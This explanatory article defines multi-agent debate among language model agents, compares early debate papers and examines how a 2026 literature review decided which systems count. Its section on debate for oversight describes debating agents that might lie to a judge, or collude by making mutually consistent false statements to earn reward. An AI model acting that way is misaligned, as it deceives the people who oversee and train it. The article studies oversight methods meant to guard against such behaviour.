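# Defining multi-agent debate among language model agents: which interaction patterns count and which do not

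## Language model agents and the ways they exchange answers

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model, or several different models, answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. The earliest studies date from 2023. Most of them aimed to improve accuracy on mathematics and general-knowledge questions; later work applied the method to medical diagnosis, fake-news detection, programming and the grading of text written by other models. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of the term. Much of the dispute over a given system concerns the facts of which agent reads whose text and when, and a few terms are enough to describe these.

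### What an agent is and what it reads

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation. An agent is a language model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. Some definitions require much more. The common one, as Motger and colleagues report it, is an autonomous system that reasons, plans, remembers and uses tools to act toward a goal. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) breaks an agent into a model m, an objective o, an environment e, an input x and an output y, related by y = m(o, e, x). For a language model, most of these parts are text. The agent's memory is typically its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before all other text. Its environment is the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once.

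Other researchers require less of an agent. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a base model with a prompt that assigns it a role. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "instances" and "agents" as synonyms. This minimal definition fits many debate systems, in which a program calls the same model several times with a different text each time.

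The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. For an agent to use something that it or another agent wrote earlier, the program has to include those words in the text for the new call. An agent "sees" a message only in the sense that the message is in that text. The text normally contains the agent's instructions, the question and any earlier messages the designer chose to include. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), for example, a system prompt gives the agent's role and a short description of the persona, and a second block gives the task, the input and the agent's own previous response.

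What an agent writes can also differ from what its peers read, so a description of its output doesn't establish what they received. In the committees studied in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), each member writes four things at once: a reply to a peer, a label for how much it agrees with that peer, a choice among the answer options, and a statement of its position. The other members receive only the reply.

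### Rounds and transcripts

A round is one pass in which each active agent writes a message. Papers differ in whether they number the initial answers, which agents write before reading anyone else's, as round 1 or round 0. Du and colleagues count them as round 1 in their worked example. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) do the same in *The Cost of Consensus*, where agents go through three rounds and read their peers' messages in rounds 2 and 3. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, call the initial answers round 0 and run three further rounds. "Three rounds" therefore means that agents read their peers' messages twice in *The Cost of Consensus* and three times in *Who Convinced Whom?*.

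Timing within a round varies too. In a simultaneous round, all agents write at once without seeing the others' messages from that round. In a sequential round, they take turns, so later agents read messages from that round that earlier agents could not.

The transcript is the full set of messages that a run produces, though no agent has to see all of it. Li and colleagues describe a multi-agent system with two rules. The first sets which agent writes at each step and what text it receives. The second turns the question and the finished transcript into a final answer. The first rule is the one to look for when deciding whether a system is a debate, but papers often leave it to an appendix of prompts.

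### One question, five arrangements

For example, three agents, A, B and C, all copies of one model, might answer the question "What is 6 + 18 ÷ 2?" Their answers can differ because the designers of such systems usually let the model sample its words with some randomness. A and B work from left to right, adding 6 and 18 to get 24, then dividing by 2 to get 12. C divides first to get 9, then adds 6 and answers 15. C is right by the usual order of operations and the majority is wrong, but the arrangements would work in the same way if the majority were right and C were wrong.

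In independent voting, each agent sees its instructions and the question, and writes once. The program then counts the answers 12, 12 and 15 and returns 12, the most common. No agent sees the count or the other agents' answers. When the answers are repeated samples from a single model, the method is usually called self-consistency. "Independent" here means that the agents do not communicate. Their answers are not necessarily statistically independent, as Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, and copies of one model may well share a bad habit such as working from left to right.

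Some votes are not independent in this sense, because the agents read each other's answers before voting. In *Voting or Consensus?*, the voting prompt gives each agent a numbered list of all the agents' solutions, and the agent replies with only the number of the one it judges best. In the example, A would read "12", "12" and "15" before voting.

Self-reflection begins in the same way and adds a second call. The program gives each agent the question again, along with its own earlier answer, and prompts it to reconsider. A and B each receive their own 12, and C receives its own 15. A might redo the calculation, include the division it had missed and change its answer to 15. C's output cannot have caused the change, because A never received it.

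Designs differ in how much of its earlier work the agent gets back. Hao and colleagues return only the answer, under the words "Your previous round answer", while Batra and colleagues return the whole previous response so the agent can reread its reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna call their version isolated self-correction.

In one-way feedback, a critic comments on a writer's work. Suppose A is the writer, C is the critic and B takes no part. A receives the question and writes a draft that ends in 12. C receives the question, A's draft and an instruction to look for errors, and writes that the division comes before the addition. A then receives the question, its own draft and C's comment, and writes a final version, which may change the answer to 15 or keep 12, and the run ends. Text has passed in both directions, but C never sees A's response to its comment, so it cannot argue further for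 the comment or withdraw it.

Papers use the label "reflection" for different patterns. Batra and colleagues use it when each agent reconsiders alone. The workflow that Li and colleagues call "reflection" has two agents, a reasoner and a reviser. The reviser reads the reasoner's solution, critiques it and writes the improved solution. In the example, C would criticize A's 12 and produce the final answer, and A would never see the critique.

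A pipeline divides the job into subtasks, so no agent answers the whole question and the agents never produce the three first answers. Suppose A plans, B carries out the first operation and C carries out the second. A sees the question and writes its usual plan: add 6 and 18, then divide by 2. B sees the plan and writes 24. C sees the number 24 and the instruction to halve it, and writes 12. If C had answered the whole question alone, it would have written 15, but its subtask was to halve a number. Tran and colleagues compare MetaGPT, a well-known pipeline, to an assembly line.

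Some pipelines also give later agents the original question. In the plan-and-execute workflow of Li and colleagues, a planner receives the question, and an executor receives both the question and the plan. If C also received the original question, it might detect that the plan was wrong and write 15 anyway. A and B would already have finished, and C would send no message back to them.

In the remaining exchange, all three agents read each other's responses and revise. The initial answers are round 0, and up to this point the run is identical to independent voting. In round 1 the program calls all three agents again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives the exact layout of the text for a system of three. Agent A gets the heading "These are the recent opinions from other agents", then the full responses of B and C, its own most recent response, an instruction to use the opinions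 "carefully as additional advice" and revise, and finally the question. A and B therefore each read a 12 and a 15 from the other agents, along with their own 12. C reads 12 from both A and B, along with its own 15.

A and B may follow C's working, see that division comes first and change their answers to 15. C may give way to its two peers, who agree on 12. All three may keep their answers, or A may change to 15 in the same round that C changes to 12, since neither can see what the other is about to write. In round 2 the program repeats the procedure with the round 1 responses. In the layout of Choi and colleagues, the text no longer includes the round 0 responses by then, so if C gave way in round 1, its original argument is still visible only if some agent repeated it. Qian's committees keep the earlier turns of the discussion in the text, so agents can still read an argument after its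 author has abandoned it.

Designers also vary how much of a peer's message an agent sees. Hao and colleagues run one version in which agents see only their peers' answers and another in which they also see the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning lets A check the division step by step, instead of learning only that one peer got 15. Bertalanič and Fortuna pass on the final answer, a stated confidence from 0 to 100 and a shortened rationale. When there are many agents, Du and colleagues have a model condense all the peers' responses into a single summary. Designers can also let an agent receive messages from only some of its peers. If A receives messages only from B, which also answered 12, it doesn't learn that anyone disagrees.

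The order in which agents write also affects which answers they see. Suppose the agents take turns, with A first. A reads the round 0 responses and changes its answer to 15 because of C's argument. B then reads A's new message and C's old one, so it sees two peers answering 15. In a simultaneous round, it would have seen only one.

After the last round, the system must reduce the three responses to one answer. In many systems the program takes a vote, but Li and colleagues have a further agent read the final answers and pick the most frequent. In Choi and colleagues' account, voting applies the counting rule to the round 0 answers, and debate applies the same rule after T rounds of reading and revising, so debate with T = 0 is the same as voting.

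### Why the boundary matters

Suppose a team reports that three agents with one round of exchange answered more questions correctly than a single agent with one attempt. Besides exchanging answers, the larger system pooled several answers and gave every agent a second try. Neither requires an exchange, since independent voting also pools answers and self-reflection also gives an agent a second try. If voting or self-reflection would have produced the same gain, the gain should not be attributed to debate.

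The transcript alone does not show why A changed its answer from 12 to 15 after reading C. C may have persuaded it, but A might have made the same change if the program had simply asked it to reconsider; Qian notes that asking a model again can be enough to change its answer. For this reason, Choi and colleagues compare debate with a vote on the initial answers, and Batra and colleagues compare it with agents that reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. If a paper compares what it calls a debate only with a single attempt, both explanations remain possible.

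Where the boundary is drawn also determines which studies a review includes. Tran and colleagues, who study collaboration in general, count majority voting as a simple form of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) lists "Independent" as a multi-agent architecture, alongside centralized, decentralized and hybrid ones. Motger and colleagues require discussion between agents, which excludes systems whose agents never communicate. Averaging results across all the studies that fit the broader definitions would mix voting systems with debates, so the average would be a poor measure of the effect of reading a peer's answer.

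## What the first papers meant by debate

Much of the disagreement over what counts as a debate goes back to four early papers that use the word for different procedures. The first, from 2018, is about how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. The other three, from 2023, are about getting better output from existing language models. The four papers differ on whether the agents should oppose each other, whether they should end up agreeing, and whether anyone should judge them.

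### A contest in front of a judge

A common way to train an AI system is to have people rate its behavior and to reward the behavior they rate highly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, note that this can fail when the task is too hard for people to judge, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second agent could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, so the first agent needs a chance to respond. They propose that the agents continue until their disagreement narrows to something a person can check.

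The simplest version has two agents and a human judge:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to win as often as possible.

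The judge needs instructions too. The authors suggest, for example, that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing".

In the paper's example, two agents debate where to go on vacation, with Alice answering Alaska and Bob answering Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob until Alice says that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Each statement answers the one before it, so the judge follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of points and counterpoints, and neither agent lists every consideration, such as the beaches or the weather in February. For this to work, an agent can't change its answer halfway. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she should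 lose, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

The agents are opponents because only one of them can win, not because anyone assigns them sides as in a school debating contest. Irving and colleagues stress that the agents choose what to argue for, and that both may argue for the same thing. They hope that well-trained agents would both tell the truth and compete over who does so most convincingly. This hope depends on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

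They also give a theoretical argument for why a weak judge might be enough. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. Suppose Alice makes one statement, x, and Bob makes one reply, y. Alice is sure to win only if some x holds up against every possible y, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If Alice makes a statement and nobody replies, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters allow the same judge to settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains all of NP and, for example, perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

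Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. The judge can't check a million numbers, so Alice must also state how many primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about twenty splits only a single number is in dispute. The judge checks whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues call such results only analogies, since real debaters are not perfect and real judges are not programs.

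Their one experiment with results used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and no language. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then chose between the two claims. The players could pick pixels that helped their case but could not misreport them. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, where a win meant beating all nine possible false digits. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

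The experimenters decided which player was honest, and a search procedure that could consult the judge chose the players' moves. The result therefore shows that a limited judge can learn more from pixels chosen by opponents than from random ones, but not that training would make an agent honest. The authors also suggest assigning sides at random when people act as the debaters, because two people might otherwise both choose to tell the truth. The experiments thus assigned sides, but the proposed training game does not.

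In the original framework, the honest debater may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. To address this, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. In more recent work on debate for oversight, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, connect debate to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

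### Copies of a model that revise toward one answer

Du and colleagues instead wanted to get better answers from language models without retraining them, because the models of 2023 often stated false facts and made mistakes in reasoning. They compare their method to a person who solves an exam question in two ways and, if the results differ, checks both until they match. The procedure is the one A, B and C followed with 6 + 18 ÷ 2. Each agent first answers alone. Then, for a set number of rounds, it reads the full responses of all the others and revises its own. If the agents still disagree after the last round, the program takes the majority answer.

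The authors call the text that asks for a revision a "consensus prompt". It opens with "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents", followed by the solutions. The short debate prompt then asks for an updated response "Based off the opinion of other agents", while the long debate prompt asks for one "Using the opinion of other agents as additional advice". The authors named the prompts for the length of the debates they produce. Agents given the long prompt took longer to agree but ended with more accurate answers.

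Neither wording calls for a consensus, and neither do the prompts for the individual tasks. None of those prompts instructs an agent to attack a peer's answer or defend its own. The most demanding one, for multiple-choice questions, instructs the agent to examine its own solution and those of the others step by step. The agents came to agree anyway. The authors found the models "agreeable" and suggest that this may result from training on human feedback. They also note that nothing guarantees that the agents will converge, and the majority vote decides the answer when they don't.

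Du and colleagues used three agents and two rounds by default to limit computation. Their released code and their worked example both count the initial answers as a round, and the code shows agents their peers' answers in every round after that. By this count, a default run has six model calls and only one exchange. Each agent reads its peers' initial answers and revises its own once, and the run ends before it can see how they responded to what it wrote.

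The published results may not all have come from runs of this length. In the description of the method, a round of debate begins after the initial responses, so two rounds would mean two exchanges. The released scripts for school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and biographies use three agents and two rounds, but the arithmetic script uses two agents and three rounds. The script that scores the school mathematics opens a results file whose name indicates three agents and three rounds. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore report the number of exchanges as well as the number of rounds.

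The code calls the agents one after another but always passes on the responses from the previous round, so the agents in effect answer simultaneously within each round. Each agent's record keeps everything it has read and written, so in a longer run it can still read its peers' first answers. With a single agent, there are no peer messages to show, so the code prompts the agent to double-check its own answer, which is self-reflection.

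Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Du and colleagues compare one agent answering once, three agents whose answers go to a majority vote, and three agents debating. In the final version of the paper, from 2024, the results on three of the tasks were:

| Task | One agent | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
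| Multiple-choice exam questions | 63.9% | 67.0% | 71.1% |

On each of these tasks, voting alone gives roughly half of the improvement over a single agent. The first version of the paper made debate look better, because it reported 69.0% for voting on arithmetic and no voting result for the exam questions. The remaining gap between voting and debate is four to seven points, and each figure has a standard error of two to five points, so these three tasks are weak evidence that reading peers' answers helps. The difference was clearer on a test of whether models could name a legal chess move, where voting scored 36.0% and debate scored 45.2%.

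Debate sometimes produced a correct answer that no agent had initially proposed, which voting can't do. In one example, ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, calculated how long an interrupted download would take. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's reasoning, ChatGPT gave the correct answer of 160. But some debates converged on a wrong answer, and the agents then confidently affirmed that it was correct.

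### An affirmative side, a negative side and a judge

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, also wanted better answers, but they doubted that a model that has settled on a wrong answer can get away from it by reviewing its own work. They therefore added an agent whose job is to disagree. They named the system MAD, and the abbreviation has since spread to multi-agent debate in general. In their words, the agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the debate:

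1. A shared prompt gives the agents the topic and tells them that they need not fully agree, because the aim is to find the correct answer.
2. The affirmative side gives its answer and reasons.
3. The negative side reads them. Its prompt includes the sentence "You disagree with the affirmative side's points" and asks for its reasons and its own answer.
4. The judge, also a language model, reads the debate so far and decides whether it contains the correct solution. If it does, the debate ends.
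5. If it does not, the two sides speak again, for at most three iterations. If the judge has still not accepted a solution by then, it extracts one from the whole debate.

The prompts require the negative side to oppose the affirmative side, even when the affirmative side is right, but they don't assign either side a particular answer. The affirmative side gives whatever answer it would have given anyway.

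One of the tasks was to translate Chinese sentences whose literal translation is wrong. A sentence about destroying an enemy division uses a verb that literally means "eat up". The affirmative side proposed "Eat up an enemy division", and the negative side proposed "Eliminate an enemy division". After the first iteration, the judge had no clear preference. The affirmative side then argued that "eliminate" loses the sense of devouring, and the negative side replied that in a military context the verb means complete destruction. The judge chose "eliminate" and ended the debate without a consensus, since the affirmative side had not given way.

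GPT-3.5 alone solved 26.0% of 200 arithmetic puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Self-reflection raised this to 27.5%, voting over repeated samples to 29.5%, and the debate to 37.0%. GPT-4, a stronger model, solved 51.0% on its own. Professional translators rated the debate's translations of sentences with ambiguous words, like the one about the enemy division, at 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for GPT-3.5 alone and 3.41 for GPT-4 alone.

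#### How much disagreement to demand

Liang and colleagues also tested four instructions about disagreement on the ambiguous-word sentences. One required both sides to reach full consensus on every point. The default said only that full agreement was not necessary. Another asked the sides to disagree on most of the debate, with a little consensus on less significant points. The last required them to disagree on every point, and their measured disagreement was 0.988 on a scale from 0 to 1.

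Good translations required some disagreement, but demanding it on every point did not give the best results. The authors suspect that agents who may never concede anything try to win instead of looking for the right answer. That explanation is a guess, and the test covered only one kind of translation problem. Still, the strength of the instruction affected the results, so "the agents were told to disagree" is too coarse a description of a system.

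The judge's power to end a debate also mattered. Most debates ended after one iteration. When the experimenters forced every debate to run for a fixed number of iterations, the translations were best after the first, but they still scored lower than those from debates the judge could end. The translators' average rating fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.49 with four, which the authors attribute to the models' difficulty with long texts.

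#### Whether the judge is fair

In another test, Liang and colleagues counted how often the judge chose each side's answer in 200 debates. When GPT-4 played all three parts, the negative side won 124 times and the affirmative side 67, with 9 ties. They consider this a benefit because the first answer to a hard question is often wrong, and the negative side's role is to correct it.

They then kept GPT-4 as the judge and let GPT-3.5 take one of the sides. GPT-4 won 136 to 52 as the negative side and 120 to 77 as the affirmative side, even though the affirmative side usually lost. The authors conclude that a judge prefers the side that runs on its own model and may therefore be unfair when the debaters use different models. They recommend using one model for all the roles or choosing a judge that differs from the debaters.

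The recommendation is sensible, but GPT-4 was the stronger model and may simply have given better answers, which would also explain the numbers. The comparison can't distinguish favoritism from good judgment because it includes neither a GPT-3.5 judge for the same debates nor human ratings of which answers were right. The result is a reason to check for bias when debaters use different models, but the size of the bias remains unknown.

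The arrangement with two sides and a moderator has become standard. AgentScope's *Multi-Agent Debate*, a documentation page for an agent-building library, has nearly the same prompts for the affirmative and negative sides, and a moderator that can declare the debate finished.

### Referees with different roles

In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had agents evaluate text written by other models. People often evaluate text in groups because a single rater may be biased or inconsistent, and the authors wanted their agents to work as a team too. Each agent reads a question and two competing answers, and learns from its prompt that other referees have the same assignment and that it should discuss the matter with them before making its final judgment.

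The prompts give the agents different roles: a member of the general public, a critic, a news author, a psychologist and a scientist. Most of these roles direct the agent's attention to some aspect of the text or give it a professional background. Only the critic's prompt tells the agent to question the judgments of others. By default, two agents take turns for two rounds, though the authors also tried simultaneous messages and summaries.

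Chan and colleagues write that, unlike Du and colleagues, they do not explicitly ask the agents to reach a consensus. Their program takes a majority vote when the agents choose between two texts, and an average when they give scores. The two systems are closer than this suggests, because the prompts of Du and colleagues don't ask for a consensus either, and their program also falls back on a vote. The systems differ mainly in what their designers hoped for. Du and colleagues treat convergence as the natural end of a debate, while Chan and colleagues also accept a split among the referees.

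Referees may still reach agreement when they are free to disagree. In the sample discussion that Chan and colleagues print, three agents compare two answers about dealing with stress. Alice prefers the second answer because it is more detailed. Bob agrees but points out that the first is more concise, and Carol thinks they are equally good. Alice keeps her view for another turn, but the discussion ends with the two answers judged equal, as the human raters also judged them. Chan and colleagues list "seeking consensus" among the behaviors they observed.

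The main test used 80 open-ended questions and measured how often the system's verdict matched that of human annotators. With ChatGPT, accuracy rose from 53.8% for a single agent to 60.0% for the discussion, a gain of five correct verdicts. With GPT-4, it rose from 61.3% to 63.8%, a gain of two. When all the ChatGPT agents had the same role description, the discussion scored 53.8%, the same as a single agent. The authors conclude that different roles are essential, but a difference of five verdicts is weak evidence for such a general claim.

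### Debate for answers and debate for oversight

The table compares the four procedures in their default forms.

| | Irving and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let people train AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly | Make a model's answers more accurate | Correct answers that are intuitive but wrong | Evaluate text more as human raters do |
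| Opposition | Only one agent can win, but each chooses its own answer | Not requested; initial answers may happen to differ | The negative side's prompt tells it to disagree | Not required; roles differ, and the critic questions others |
| Consensus | Not a goal, though both agents may give the same answer | Hoped for, with a majority vote if it fails | Not required | Not requested; the program votes or averages |
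| Judge | A person, or a model trained to predict that person's verdicts | None | A language model, which can also end the debate | None; the debaters are themselves the evaluators |
| Who sees what | Debaters see the question and all statements; the judge may see only the parts of a large question that they reveal | Each agent sees the others' full responses from the previous round | Debaters and judge see the debate so far | Agents speak in turn and see what others have said |

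Du and colleagues group their work with that of Liang's and Chan's teams as debate used at inference time (while a model is answering a question) to improve performance. They contrast it with debates meant to help a less informed judge decide. Several differences in the table follow from these two purposes.

One difference between the two kinds of debate is what counts as success. A debate for answers succeeds if the final answer is right more often than the same model's answer without debate, while a debate for oversight succeeds if the judge decides correctly more often than the same judge would alone. In the digit experiment, the honest player knew the right digit from the start, and the only uncertainty was whether the judge would identify it. In the arithmetic experiment of Du and colleagues, no agent had access to the correct answer. Comparing or averaging the two results would make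 no sense, because the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% in the digit experiment and the rise from 67.0% to 81.8% in the arithmetic experiment measure different things.

The purposes also explain why the papers take opposite views of changing one's mind. Du and colleagues want an agent to adopt a better solution when it reads one. In the vacation debate, an agent that drops its answer loses. Irving and colleagues concede that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other. But their judge relies on each agent to argue its case as strongly as it can, because the judge may not be able to see a flaw that neither agent mentions.

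For the same reason, oversight needs agents with opposed interests. Irving and colleagues consider but reject rewarding both agents whenever both behave honestly. The judge cannot independently check whether the agents are honest, so they could earn the reward by making false statements that are consistent with each other. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that they are right. When the purpose of debate is a better answer, the agents earn no such reward for misleading anyone, and the danger is that they share a mistake or give in too easily. Having the agents oppose each other is one possible remedy, which Liang and colleagues use but Du and colleagues do not.

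A judge is also essential when debate is used for oversight and optional otherwise. Irving and colleagues proposed debate only because the judge's abilities are limited. Since people could still outperform most AI systems in 2018, they suggested imitating those limits by hiding information from the judge. In the work of Liang and colleagues, the judge chooses an answer, and a weak judge is only a disadvantage. When GPT-3.5 debated before Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model, translators rated the results at 3.47, against 3.69 with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The debaters mattered more, since Vicuna debaters with a GPT-3.5 judge scored 3.25.

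The debates also take place at different times. Du et al., Liang et al. and Chan et al. run a debate for every question a user asks. Irving et al. propose debate as part of training, after which the agent can state its answer without debating. The finished system might therefore be a single agent.

Other features reveal little about the purpose. The system built by Liang and colleagues has two opposing sides and a judge, like the 2018 proposal, but is meant to improve answers. ChatEval can look like oversight because its agents evaluate the work of other models, but they answer the question of which text is better themselves instead of helping a weaker judge to decide. Taking turns doesn't indicate either purpose. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements to remove any advantage of speaking first, and Chan and colleagues tried both turn-taking and simultaneous statements.

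Authors' descriptions of one another's systems can also be unreliable. Du and colleagues write that the debate in Liang's system continues until the agents converge, but the judge in that system can stop it while the two sides still disagree, as it did in the enemy division example. They also write that Chan and colleagues adopted their formulation of debate, but Chan and colleagues say their own stance on consensus departs from it. Later work most closely resembles the procedure of Du and colleagues. Motger and colleagues found that the field has largely settled on systems in which every agent reads every other agent's messages word for word and a vote decides the result. They also found that researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others.

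## The criteria of a 2026 review and how they were applied

The early papers disagree on consensus, opposition and judges, so none of them can serve as a test for other people's systems. Motger and colleagues needed such a test because they had to sort hundreds of papers. They started from a dictionary definition of debate, a serious discussion in which many people take part, and from the way the teams of Du, Chan and Liang had described their own systems. From these they drew up three conditions and three exclusions:

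| Counts as multi-agent debate | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Two or more AI agents hold a discussion | A single agent reflects on its own work |
| Agents can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds | One agent gives another feedback, with no actual discussion |
| The agents discuss the same task together | Agents do distinct subtasks of one goal and simply pass information along |

The right-hand column lists self-reflection, one-way feedback and the pipeline from the example of 6 + 18 ÷ 2, each beside the condition it fails. Independent voting is not listed, but it also fails because it involves no discussion.

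The table contains nothing about consensus, judges or assigned sides. Motger and colleagues treat these as differences between debates, so all three systems from 2023 qualify.

### Limits of scope

Motger and colleagues further limited their review to natural-language tasks and to debates in which all the debaters are AI agents. They were interested in debate as a way for AI systems to reason without people, and expected debates with human participants to behave differently and need different evaluation. They also rejected papers that described the debate in too little detail, were not in English, had no accessible full text or duplicated another paper.

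A paper's absence from the review is weak evidence that its system is not a debate, because these criteria don't bear on what a debate is. The digit game of Irving and colleagues falls outside the review because its players argue over images, but Motger and colleagues name debates that go beyond text as a subject for future work, which makes sense only if such debates exist. The review also allows humans in some roles. It covers ChoiceMates, in which several agents help a person choose between products and the person makes the final decision.

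### From 29 search results to 141 studies

The review searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained "MAD" or "Multi-Agent Debate" along with a term for language models or AI agents. It left out broader words such as "debate" and "discussion", which had brought in many irrelevant papers. The search was meant only to supply a reliable set of starting papers, or seeds. The review then followed citations backward to works the seeds cite, and then forward to later works that cite papers already found.

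| Stage | Papers found | Papers two authors screened | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 29 | 29 | 11 |
| Backward citations | 527 | 357 | 12 |
| Forward citations | 929 | 522 | 118 |
| Total | | 908 | 141 |

In the backward search, the second and third columns differ only because duplicates were removed. In the forward search, one author also removed 367 clearly irrelevant papers before the double screening began. Some of the 141 studies test several designs, so the review's percentages are out of 151 distinct approaches.

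The forward search supplied 118 of the 141 studies, so the collection depends heavily on which papers cite which. A debate system would be hard to find this way if its developers called it something else and cited none of the usual papers. The reviewers followed citations only one step in each direction and finished searching in July 2025, so the 2026 review includes nothing more recent.

### What an agreement of 0.70 means

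Two authors judged each screened paper independently and resolved disagreements through discussion. Before discussion, their agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa.

Kappa corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains that Pₑ is calculated by assuming each rater says yes as often as they actually did but picks the cases at random.

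Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 papers and each accepts 16, about the same share as the review accepted from its 908. If they picked at random, they would both accept a paper 0.16 × 0.16 of the time and both reject it 0.84 × 0.84 of the time, so Pₑ is about 0.73. Now suppose both accept the same 12 papers, each accepts 4 more that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 80. They agree on 92 papers, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.70.

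In this example, the two reviewers agree on 92 of 100 papers, but 80 of those agreements are rejections. At least one reviewer wanted to include each of the other 20 papers, and they disagreed on 8 of these. The real counts may differ, since Motger and colleagues report only the average, but the example shows that reviewers can reach a respectable kappa while often disagreeing about the candidates for inclusion.

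Kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 are conventionally called "substantial" agreement, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which uses the same scale for doctors' readings of shoulder injuries, describes the bands as arbitrary. Kappa also depends on the number of easy cases. If the two imaginary reviewers had both rejected only 20 papers instead of 80, the same 8 disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.58. Agreement on borderline systems alone may therefore be lower than 0.70. However, the real reviewers were deciding whether to include a paper, so some of their disagreements may have been about whether it gave enough detail, not whether it met the definition of debate.

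An earlier study by the same group allows a rough check of how consistently it identifies debate. For *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models*, Oriol, Motger and colleagues (2025) ran the same search and got the same 29 results, but had no written definition of debate. They accepted 12 seeds, and 25 papers after following citations backward. With the written criteria, the same four people accepted 11 seeds, and 23 papers at the same stage. The similar totals suggest that the group applies a fairly consistent idea of debate, and the later review's longer list of grounds for rejection may explain the small difference. Nobody has reported testing whether people outside the group would select the same papers using only the six-entry table.

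The definition affects how one reads the earlier study's own experiment. Oriol and colleagues had agents sort 621 software requirements into functional ones, about what a program should do, and non-functional ones, about qualities such as speed. One debater had to argue for "functional" and the other for "non-functional", and a judge decided. In the setting they call "MAD (n=0)", each debater wrote its argument without seeing the other's. With n = 1, each also read its opponent's argument and responded once. Accuracy was 72.6% for a single agent, 81.6% with n = 0 and 82.5% with n = 1.

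Under the 2026 review's criteria, the n = 0 setting is not a debate, because the debaters never read each other's output. This setting accounts for nine of the roughly ten points gained, while the exchange between debaters added less than one point, or about six requirements. Reviewers therefore have to apply the criteria to each configuration separately. If they classified the whole paper as a debate and recorded the nine-point gain, they would wrongly attribute that gain to discussion.

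### Other reviewers draw the line elsewhere

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) sets no test for what counts as debate. It describes systems by their agents' profiles, who communicates with whom, and how the group arrives at one answer. These categories fit a vote or a pipeline as well as they fit a debate. The listed search terms include "multi-agent" and "decision-making" but not "debate".

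As a result, Tillmann's review covers systems that Motger and colleagues would exclude. Tillmann cites steady gains with up to 40 agents, and notes that these came mainly from sampling and voting "without debate". Someone who remembered only the review's title could easily take this as evidence that larger debates work better. Tillmann also searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar and read the selected papers, so Motger and colleagues are too harsh when they criticize Tillmann for relying exclusively on an AI-assisted search tool. The missing definition is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what effect debate has.

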